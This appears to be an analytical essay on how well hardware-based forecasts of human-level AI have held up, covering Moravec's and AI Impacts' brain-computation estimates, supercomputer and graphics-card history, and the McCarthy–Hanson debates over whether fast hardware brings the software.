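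Because a brain can't run the benchmark, AI Impacts estimated its score by treating neurons as nodes and synapses as edges, and counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. It assumed 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron, which gives 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS. By this estimate, the brain is between slightly slower than Sequoia and about 27 times as fast.

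AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* spread Sequoia's $250 million price over five years and added the cost of cheap electricity, which came to about $6,100 per hour, or $0.26 per hour for each billion TEPS. A benchmarked iPad 3 would cost the same per billion TEPS if it lasted five years. At that rate, matching the brain's TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour.

AI Impacts then assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, and estimated that the cost would fall to $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029. AI Impacts wrote that if enough hardware by this measure were sufficient for human-level AI, such AI should be replacing well-paid people by then.

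Sequoia was at the bottom of the brain's range in 2015. Computers have since moved much further into that range, but the price has fallen far less than the forecast implied. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 of its H100 chips topped the November 2025 Graph500 list at 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, about 17 times Sequoia's speed and nearly two thirds of the upper estimate for the brain. If an H100 rents for $2 per hour, a billion TEPS costs about $0.04 per hour, and matching the brain's performance costs about $720 to $26,000 per hour. AI Impacts' trend implied $11 to $400 per hour by then.

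The early end of the forecast was wrong, at least for this machine, even if the assumed rent is somewhat too high. About 360 of these chips would match the bottom of the brain's range if performance scales with their number, and each would have to rent for 28 cents per hour to bring the total down to $100 per hour. For the late end, 2029, to be right, the price at the top of the range would have to fall by a factor of more than 200 from its level in late 2025. Newer chips may do better than the H100, but hardly by that much.

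The forecast failed partly because AI Impacts had no long record of TEPS prices and used the trend for FLOP/s instead. A tenfold gain in four years requires growth of 78% per year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% per year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take almost six years. AI Impacts also expected the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s to stay constant. The leading machines of 2014 achieved one to two billion TEPS per teraflop, whereas Fugaku, with 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS in June 2025, achieves less than half a billion.

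### How far the comparison goes

The energy needed per TEPS also depends on the size of the graph. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, includes a single computer at Hunan University that reaches 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of these would match the low estimate for the brain and use less than a kilowatt. But the graph in that test has only 67 million nodes and fits in one machine's memory.

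The table compares the graphs. The benchmark has 16 edges per node, which gives the numbers of edges for the computers.

| System | Trillion TEPS | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2014 | 24 | 2.2 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 204 | 8.8 trillion | 140 trillion |
| H100 cluster, November 2025 | 410 | 2.2 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Hunan University, November 2025 | 1.8 | 67 million | 1.1 billion |
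| Human brain, AI Impacts' estimate | 18 to 640 | 100 billion | 180 to 320 trillion |

AI Impacts pointed out that the brain has about a twentieth as many nodes as the largest benchmark graph of the time, but considered the number of edges more important. The brain has five to nine times as many edges as the graphs that Sequoia and the H100 cluster searched. Fugaku's graph comes closest, with more than three quarters of the lower estimate for the brain's edges. But the benchmark's random graphs are probably harder to search than a brain of the same size, because more of the brain's connections are local.

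The brain's TEPS figure is also less independent of the older estimates than AI Impacts suggested. AI Impacts multiplied synapses by spikes per second, as Merkle did in 1989, but used a lower firing rate. If the number of synapses or the firing rate is wrong, the TEPS estimate and the estimates in operations per second are wrong by the same factor. AI Impacts added a different way of measuring the computer.

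A traversed edge also may not be equivalent to a spike, because a spike's exact timing can carry information. One author expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two. A larger omission is that TEPS doesn't measure anything that happens inside a neuron. AI Impacts therefore described the figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate neurons and their firing. A simulation's total needs can far exceed that bound. Fugaku's TEPS score is within the range for a human brain, yet it could not run the detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex in real time, because that simulation also calculated the electrical activity within each cell.

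## Turning a brain figure into a date

To turn a brain figure into a date, a forecaster needs only the speed of present computers and the time they take to double in speed:

date = start year + doubling time × log2(brain figure / present speed).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. "Present speed" means the speed a given sum of money buys now. A forecast for a $1,000 computer therefore starts from a lower speed than a forecast for a supercomputer, and gives a later date.

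Munafo (2012), in *Computer History*, rates the Cray 2, a supercomputer from 1985, at 1 to 2 billion FLOP/s, and Moravec counted it as 1 billion. A brain figure of 10^13 FLOP/s is 10,000 times Moravec's figure, so speed has to double 13.3 times. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 20 years, and a supercomputer would match the brain in 2005. A brain figure of 10^14 gives 2010, and 10^15 gives 2015.

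At this rate, each factor of ten in the brain figure adds five years to the date, no matter when the forecast starts. Proponents could therefore tolerate errors that would ruin most other estimates, since someone who expects an event in forty years may not care much about a five-year error. But the published brain figures differ by far more than a factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons is a million times one teraflop, which makes the date thirty years later.

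The doubling time matters more the further away the date is. An error in the brain figure shifts every forecast by the same number of years, whereas an error in the doubling time is repeated with each doubling. In his 1998 paper, Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table shows how much the forecast date depends on the doubling time.

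| Doubling time | Effect of a tenfold error in the brain figure | Effect of a hundredfold error | Time to become a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 13 years | 40 years |

A 100-MIPS computer of 1998 was a million times slower than Moravec's brain figure of 10^8 MIPS. Its successors would reach that figure in 2018, 2028 or 2038 if speed doubled every 12, 18 or 24 months respectively. At 18 months per doubling, the brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of 10,000 to shift the date by the same twenty years.

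### Moravec's dates

Moravec first put the date about ten years away. In 2004, he recalled that when he wrote up his estimate in 1974, he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme that would connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers for a few billion dollars.

In his 1976 essay, Moravec reduced the cost to a million dollars and still expected to wait only ten years. He had collected prices for electronic parts going back to 1950. A transistor cost $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and, as part of an integrated circuit, 8 cents in 1965. He concluded that the price per electronic function fell tenfold every five years, so that a dollar bought twice as much every 18 months. But he expected prices to fall faster once microprocessors reached the mass market, as had happened with transistor radios and pocket calculators. He therefore assumed a hundredfold drop in the first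 five years and a tenfold drop in the next five, or a thousandfold drop by 1986. At the usual rate, that would have taken until 1991.

He based the starting price on an LSI-11, a small processor that cost under $500 in large quantities, plus $500 for memory. He rated this machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them would match a brain, at a cost of a billion dollars in 1976 and a million dollars in 1986.

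The forecast was much too optimistic. It implied a price of about $1 per MIPS in 1986, but according to Moravec's 1998 paper, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990. The extra drop he expected from the mass market accounts for only a factor of ten. Most of the error was probably in the starting price. Moravec must have overestimated the speed of his $1,000 machine, since the 1998 paper also reports that research groups paid $100,000 for a 1-MIPS Vax in the early 1980s.

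By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo programme for AI. He now thought that a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about 20 years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. He was about right on the hardware. The first teraflop computer, which belonged to a weapons laboratory, ran in 1996.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. His brain figure was now 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, because the second machine costs a ten-thousandth as much and arrives 20 years later. In 2004 he remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. This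 fits the book reasonably well, since its trend puts that computer in 2025.

In the 1990s, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 trillion instructions per second. That should have delayed his date by five years, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain before 2030 because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed. He could have given an even earlier date by assuming that computing power per dollar would keep doubling every 12 months, as it had in the late 1990s.

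In 1996, scientific magazines and major newspapers warned that progress in electronics might end within a decade, because the details on chips were approaching 0.1 micrometres and a new factory cost a billion dollars. Moravec replied that engineers had written similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the details were 3 micrometres wide, and that laboratories already had the solutions then. He expected components that use quantum interference to gradually replace ordinary transistors. They didn't, but the trend continued because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors and put many processors on each chip.

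Bostrom made a similar calculation for supercomputers in 1998. He expected them to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. The start of each range roughly matches a 12-month doubling time from one teraflop in 1998, and the end matches an 18-month one. The lower speed would be enough only with an efficient program of Moravec's kind, and Bostrom thought neuroscientists might know enough about the neocortex to make such a program possible by 2004 to 2008.

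### What Moravec forecast for 2010

Later writers disagree about when *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI would arrive. A 2022 issue of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, quoted on an index page titled *Hans Moravec*, gives 2010, a date that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also used against forecasts of this kind. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives 2028, and *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions, gives 2040.

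The book's forecast for 2010 concerns only the price and speed of a supercomputer. Moravec gave a separate date for AI, 2038, in the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years."

The critics' reading has some basis. Moravec thought hardware was the main obstacle, and he called a computer with 10 trillion operations per second "humanlike". If the programs followed easily, a sufficient supercomputer in 2010 would mean human-level AI soon afterwards. But his forty years to human equivalence end in 2028, close to his date for a sufficient personal computer and long after his date for the supercomputer. This fits his later view that supercomputers would be too expensive to use for AI. The book therefore forecasts a sufficient supercomputer by 2010, a sufficient personal computer by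 about 2030, and robots with human intelligence becoming common by 2038.

According to Infobae, when Dan Kagan-Kans profiled Moravec for New York magazine in 2026, he asked whether the 1988 prediction still held. Moravec answered that things were more or less on course and that it wouldn't take that long.

### The supercomputer record

In 1989 the computer engineer Gordon Bell predicted that a teraflop computer could exist by 1995 if price were no object. Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, thought the race to build one was premature. The largest parallel machines already cost $50 million to $300 million and were fast only on specialised problems. He expected microprocessors to deliver 25,000 FLOP/s per dollar by 1995, or one teraflop for $40 million.

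Intel passed one teraflop in December 1996 with part of ASCI Red, a computer for Sandia National Laboratories made from 7,264 Pentium Pro processors, the kind found in office computers. Munafo lists the complete machine, which began operating in June 1997, at a peak speed of 1.8 teraflops and a price of $55 million. That is about 33,000 FLOP/s per dollar, so the price Bell predicted arrived roughly two years late.

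Max More was president of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. In a mailing-list post that December, he put the previous record at about 360 billion FLOP/s. He joked that if fast hardware were enough, according to Moravec people should be uploading their minds within a few years, but he added that hardware was the easy part.

The date of the next milestone, 10 teraflops, depends on whether peak speed counts. IBM delivered ASCI White in August 2001. Tech Monitor reports that it had a peak speed of 12.2 teraflops but reached only about 7.2 in practice. Japan's Earth Simulator was the first to exceed 10 teraflops in practice, reaching 35 according to Datamation's *IBM Inks $290M Supercomputer Contract* (2002).

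The table compares the historical record with the earlier example, which starts from the Cray 2 and doubles every 18 months. The machines are the first on the TOP500 lists to reach each speed on the Linpack test, which uses 64-bit numbers.

| FLOP/s | Date from the formula | First machine | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2000 | ASCI Red | 1996–1997 |
| 10^13 | 2005 | Earth Simulator | 2002 |
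| 10^14 | 2010 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| 10^15 | 2015 | Roadrunner | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2025 | Summit | 2018 |
| 10^18 | 2030 | Frontier | 2022 |

Supercomputers were three to eight years ahead of the formula. Their speed doubled about every 15 months on average from the Cray 2 to Frontier, partly because buyers spent more. Frontier cost roughly $600 million, about eleven times as much as ASCI Red. Peak speed per dollar grew almost 90,000-fold from ASCI Red to Frontier, or one doubling every 18 months, so Moravec's old rule was almost exactly right for a constant budget.

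Bostrom's ranges were also right, since supercomputers reached 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018. The supercomputer Moravec predicted for 2010 came early. He noted that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 teraflops.

### Announcements of brain parity

On 19 November 2002, the Department of Energy announced a $290 million contract with IBM for two supercomputers, ASCI Purple at 100 teraflops and Blue Gene/L at 360. IBM claimed that Purple would run at close to the speed of the human brain, according to eWeek's *IBM to Build DOE Supercomputers*. In *Planned supercomputers challenge human brain*, written for the *Baltimore Sun*, Stroh (2002) more carefully reported that the claim was about the brain's "theoretical raw processing power". The following July, HPCwire (2003) still described Purple as possibly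 the first supercomputer to approach the brain.

Another news report, *US to create 'computer brain'*, estimated the brain's speed at about half a quadrillion calculations per second, roughly the speed of Purple and Blue Gene/L combined. But these were separate computers, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) planned to use Purple for nuclear weapons work and Blue Gene/L for research on subjects such as climate. Neither was meant for AI, and Moravec had expected that machines at that price would not be.

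Purple's 100 teraflops equals Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, so the announcement was reasonable by that figure. Supercomputers reached the one-teraflop figure in 1996, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, Bostrom's 10^17 in 2018, and the 10^18 figure for spiking-network emulation in 2022. The date when a computer is reported to have matched the brain therefore depends mostly on which figure the journalist or manufacturer used.

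### Cheap processors

Moravec cared more about cheap computers, which became fast mainly through graphics cards developed for video games. The table gives the cards' launch prices and the peak speeds stated by their manufacturers.

| Launch | Graphics card | Trillion operations per second | Number format | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | AMD Radeon HD 4850 | 1 | 32-bit | $199 |
| March 2017 | NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 32-bit | $699 |
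| December 2017 | NVIDIA Titan V | 110 | 16-bit, for multiplying matrices | $2,999 |
| January 2025 | NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 105 | 32-bit | $1,999 |

By these ratings, hardware capable of 10 trillion operations per second was available for under $1,000 in 2017, thirteen years earlier than *Mind Children* predicted. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) also judges the forecast accurate. Its example is the RTX 4090, a 2022 card that runs at about 80 teraflops and cost $2,000 to $4,000 at the time of the review, or very roughly $750 to $1,500 in 1988 dollars.

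The date for 100 trillion operations per second is less clear, because it depends on how many bits each number has. The Titan V reached that speed in 2017, but only when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 reached it with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in 2025, at a list price of about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, just as Moravec had forecast in 1998. At 64 bits, the format used for supercomputer records, even the RTX 4090 reaches only a little over one teraflop. If Carlsmith is right that 8-bit arithmetic is adequate for synapses, the shorter formats are the relevant ones.

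A graphics card also differs somewhat from the machine Moravec had in mind. His 1998 figure counts the instructions of a general-purpose computer, while a graphics card is fast only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, executes about 3 × 10^11 instructions per second, one three-hundredth of what he thought a brain requires. Simulating neurons or searching an image for edges consists largely of repeated operations, so the comparison with graphics cards is fair for much of the work, though perhaps not for all of it.

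Memory fell further behind. The 1988 forecast included 100 terabits, or 12.5 terabytes, and the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about a five-hundredth of that. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* notes that the forecast has come true if Moravec meant disks, but may not come true until 2030 if he meant working memory.

Chip prices also leave out much of the cost of a large machine. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) used the price of the cheapest chips to estimate the cost of 30 petaflops, which it took as the rough consensus for the brain. That estimate had fallen about sevenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. But an actual machine would cost far more, according to the article, because it would also need power supplies, cooling and circuits to connect the chips. The article's brain figure is also 300 times Moravec's, a difference of about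 twelve years at 18 months per doubling.

### Hardware dates and AI dates

From the late 1980s on, Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive some time after the hardware for it. He predicted in his 1998 paper that cheap computers would be powerful enough in the 2020s, but that machines would take another half century to match people at everything. In a 1999 article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and human-level machines by 2040. He thought his schedule was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run" (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*).

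His short-term predictions were certainly too bold. *Mind Children* predicted a general-purpose home robot within ten years. Almost twenty years later, a reader reviewing the book pointed out that the robot still didn't exist, even though the computing power did. The dates for human-level AI, from 2028 to the late 2040s, have not yet passed.

His earlier forecasts have failed, but they don't all test the same thing. Neither the hardware nor human-level AI arrived in 1986, so we can't tell from this failure whether AI follows once computers are fast enough. By 2010 several supercomputers had exceeded 10 teraflops for years without producing human-level AI. This is weak evidence that such machines aren't enough on their own, because their owners were mostly using them to simulate physics.

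Cheap graphics cards provide a better test. By 2017, an AI researcher could buy a card that performed 10 trillion operations per second for less than $1,000, and many used one every day. Human-level AI did not follow within a few years, so either the brain figure in *Mind Children* was too low or the researchers lacked something other than speed. Bostrom's hope for neuroscience also failed, since nobody in 2008 could replace groups of neocortical neurons with efficient programs that did the same work.

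The hardware record can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows when a given speed became affordable, not whether that speed is enough. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* calls it very plausible that the first human-level AI could run on a supercomputer from the 2010s, although training it might take much more. If so, Moravec was right about the hardware of 2010, but the program to run on it was missing.

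## Whether enough hardware brings the software

Even if a supercomputer of 2010 could have run a human-level program, nobody had written one, so the argument depends on whether fast hardware leads researchers to such a program. Moravec thought it would. McCarthy, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, thought that AI lacked ideas more than computing speed, and that the ideas of 1976 might fail even on computers a billion times as powerful. He doubted that a million-fold increase in processing power was sufficient or strictly necessary, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" it.

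Moravec had also claimed that researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force, meaning by trying enormous numbers of possibilities. McCarthy called this "simply false". By Moravec's own numbers, one image required two days of PDP-10 time, and he had already used several times that much. A demonstration would take only about nine hours on the newer KL-10.

McCarthy kept this view for more than thirty years. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." He thought that a program has only those abilities whose mechanisms its designers understand well enough to write down, and that when a computer needs a huge amount of computation to match a person at a task, its designers have failed to understand how to do the task efficiently. He added that most AI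 researchers thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so no one could predict when it would arrive.

In *Future of AI Technology*, Marvin Minsky (1992) wrote that modern machines were fast enough to run almost any program researchers could create. He thought progress in understanding language was slow because computers lacked access to meaning. Edge's chapter *Smart Machines* similarly claims that computers are powerful enough to simulate an artificial mind, provided that someone can describe one clearly enough to program it.

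But researchers write programs that suit the computers they have. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, argued that slow machines had biased AI research towards methods that ran quickly on a single serial processor. Researchers then spent years optimising programs before anyone had one that worked. If Hall was right, Minsky's observation is only weak evidence that hardware was adequate, because slow hardware may have kept researchers from trying programs that needed faster machines.

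### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that decades of faster computers had produced so little AI because AI researchers did not have those computers. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

Researchers had used hardware improvements to buy cheaper computers. In the 1960s, a few million dollars bought a laboratory a good fraction of 1 MIPS. For most of the 1970s, laboratories used PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. During the 1980s, the price of a 1-MIPS machine fell from $100,000 for a Vax to about $10,000 for a Sun-3 workstation and then $1,000 for a personal computer. Moravec (1998) adds in *The big freeze* that funding fell while the number of computers grew, so the field bought more machines instead of faster ones.

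By 1990, researchers had little reason to buy anything cheaper, and the computing speed available to AI programs began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years, programs learned to transcribe continuous speech, and robots drove across country. In 1996, a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

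Moravec also listed what robot vision programs could do at each speed:

| Speed in MIPS | Task in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Map the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Researchers had programs that found objects in clutter, but these took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work would take about 3.6 seconds. The software for this task already existed and needed only a faster computer to be useful.

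In optical character recognition, faster computers changed how people wrote the programs. At 10 MIPS, programmers designed detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed similarly. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech recorded from thousands of volunteers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. Faster computers let programmers leave part of the design to a learning procedure, so hardware could to some extent replace the understanding that McCarthy thought essential.

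The timing alone doesn't show that hardware caused the progress. By the 1990s, researchers also had methods from thirty more years of research and larger collections of digital text and speech. To separate these causes, someone would have to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Moravec reported no such comparison.

### Chess

Chess came closer to testing whether enough hardware brings the software, because its researchers never lost access to powerful machines. A winning program was good advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored computer chess at various times from 1960 onwards. Moravec also named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as fields that kept access to the largest computers, but much of that work was secret.

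The best chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is 23 doublings, with an average gain of roughly 80 rating points per doubling. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful scoring of positions, but he thought added speed contributed most.

Deep Blue had 256 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position. Moravec multiplied the two figures to get 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue's builders did not claim it was intelligent, only that it was fast and had a lot of stored and tuned chess knowledge.

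McCarthy thought that this success missed the point of the research. A Russian colleague, Alexander Kronrod, had called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case for studying general mechanisms. McCarthy complained that chess programmers behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. Their programs replaced understanding with computation, and he expected better understanding to produce human-level programs that needed far less computation. Chess programs on ordinary phones now beat the best human players, so Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS were clearly more than the game required.

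McCarthy's counterexample was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007 despite considerable effort. He thought they lacked a mechanism that good players use, which is to mentally divide the board into smaller situations, analyse each, and then consider how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its designers had used a great deal of computation to train neural networks to judge positions, using human games and games the program played against itself. As McCarthy had expected, a new method was necessary, but the designers did not first have to work out how people divide the board.

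Enough hardware for a single task such as chess could also be cheap. In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, the engineer Dan Clemmensen guessed that one reprogrammable $20 chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. A desktop computer with 256 of them would match Deep Blue for less than $6,000 in added hardware, and could be reprogrammed for other tasks. In his view, human-level AI would then be "merely" a matter of programming. Matching Moravec's figure for the brain would take thirty such machines, with about $180,000 in added hardware. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded that if Clemmensen's guess was right.

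### Hanson's questions

Robin Hanson had two objections to Moravec's account. The first was about whose computer determines the pace of research. Hanson wrote that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up research by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If progress depends on the fastest machine available to anyone in the field, he argued, Moravec had to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990.

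Moravec answered that AI researchers had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one. He added that parallel machines such as the CM-2 had been too awkward to help. By his reckoning, giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have made each remaining researcher's computing a hundred times more powerful, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even with that cut, by Moravec's logic, progress would have been faster, and asked whether Moravec recommended the same policy for 1998.

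Moravec responded with a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. A workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The budget is $200 million a year, which at first pays for 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation. The table gives his four scenarios. The last column is a recalculation in which the salaries of the people who leave also go into computers.

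| Researchers | Computing power for each, in workstations | Human-level AI, Moravec | With salaries spent on computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | Year 18 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | Year 16 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | Year 13 |

Moravec apparently redistributed only the computers and overlooked the salaries, although with ten supercomputers some of the savings would go to support staff. The larger problem is that the model's dates depend on hardware alone. In each scenario he assumed that the remaining researchers would make every necessary discovery by the time the computer was ready, but he didn't believe this of the group of ten. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error, because many discoveries depend on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets."

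Hanson pointed out that Moravec's model lacked a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with a given amount of computing could carry out each year. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all AI research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nothing in the model rules out this plan, though few people would accept it, because discoveries build on earlier ones.

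Under pressure, Moravec said he was sure that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight (100 trillion operations per second, his own estimate for the brain). He therefore conceded that a sudden gift of a brain's worth of computing would not soon lead them to human-level AI. His third step requires hardware to improve gradually while many people experiment with it. He had some reason to expect such experiments to succeed, because evolution had produced human intelligence in, by his estimate, no more than 10^18 survival experiments, including failures.

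Hanson's second objection was to Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought progress there required faster computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought a lack of knowledge held programs back. If they were right, progress in chess and vision tells us little about those other problems.

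Moravec thought these researchers had misjudged their own problems. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy had tried to reproduce conscious reasoning, he wrote, but most human intelligence is unconscious and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he expected larger AI systems to need far more data gathering than before, and he hoped commercial robots would provide the money and motive for it.

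Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist in Poland, also doubted that speed was enough. He cited the fifth-generation project, a Japanese AI programme that had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but "not much came out" of it. Problems such as representing common-sense knowledge remained. Moravec replied that most AI researchers still underestimated scale. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. The computers available to AI had fallen short of a human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

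Moravec also suggested in the commentary that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, and that competition would then lead to the best balance between people and machines. Microsoft did this two decades later as the main investor in OpenAI. But the knowledge that made the investment worthwhile came mostly from text on the Internet, not from robots.

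### Copying a brain without understanding it

Merkle had faced a similar challenge in 1989. Thomas Donaldson, writing on a mailing list about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), thought Merkle's brain figure might be wrong by a factor of ten but dismissed this as "trivia". He asked what such a figure meant at all. Besides speed, a computer needs software and a suitable arrangement of its parts. A machine designed for one problem can be slow at another, so no single speed shows how well it will perform.

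Merkle (1989), in *Brain Computational Memory Limits*, agreed that software and design were necessary but thought that engineers could copy both from the brain. Once they could image a brain with molecular precision, they would work out how each small part responds to its inputs, reproduce those responses in a computer, and connect the parts as in the original. The machine would have human abilities even if the "grand pattern" stayed mysterious. Merkle thought it more likely that researchers would combine clues from the brain with attempts to write intelligent programs, and would eventually understand both.

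Copying every neuron and synapse is a good answer to the claim that nobody can build a mind without understanding it, but it requires a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec's 10^14 assumes efficient programs, and writing them takes the understanding that Merkle hoped to do without. A copy therefore needs something closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s or more.

Copying also depends on knowing the local function of each part, which has proved hard to learn. The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* already provides much of the "grand pattern", but researchers have lacked the local function, which Merkle expected to be the easier part.

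Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that computers might well match the brain's hardware long before anyone could program them to be as intelligent as a person. Software improves too, and programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners did. But nobody knew how good the brain's software was, and people might still be unable to equal it when the hardware arrived.

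In that case, Hanson expected brain emulation to come first. He compared it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as he understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. He argued that a good enough model of these units should exist because a brain keeps working despite small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not matter much either. He admitted that the model might be hard to find.

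So far, Hanson has been right that hardware can arrive well before the software, at least if one of the lower estimates of the brain's computing power is correct. But emulation has not come first. It is still a small field, while AI systems that learn from text and images already do a good deal of skilled work. Hanson compared writing intelligent software from scratch with copying it from a brain, and learning from data is a third approach. Like an emulation, a trained network can work without anyone understanding how, but it doesn't require scanning a brain.

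In 2007, McCarthy wrote that the idea of a "child machine" that improves by reading and experience dated from the 1940s and would eventually work. But programs in 2007 could not learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, and they understood language too poorly to learn much by reading.

### Searle, Lanier and Kurzweil

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up what to write in a rulebook. The answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but the person does not understand them.

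McCarthy took Searle to be saying that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. This overstates Searle's position, since he allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Kurzweil replied to Searle that the person in the Chinese room only acts as a processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. He argued that Searle's reasoning would also imply that a brain cannot understand anything, because no single neuron does.

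Whether Searle is right makes little difference to the forecast. Moravec, Merkle and Kurzweil were predicting what machines would be able to do, and in Searle's example the room answers every question correctly. If he is right, a machine that does everything a person can do could still be built on schedule, but it might not understand any of what it does.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a more practical objection in a 2000 essay, arguing that hardware improves exponentially but software does not. In his view, large programs become unwieldy and fail in unexpected ways, and faster computers merely let programmers write bigger ones. Kurzweil answered that software was also improving, though more slowly, and that engineers could take designs from the brain as they learned more about it.

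Even some people who expected rapid change shared Lanier's worry. In an email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of a technological singularity, ranked the ways the future might go. He put a very fast takeoff first and no singularity second, because people might never get beyond software engineering and might fail to manage complexity.

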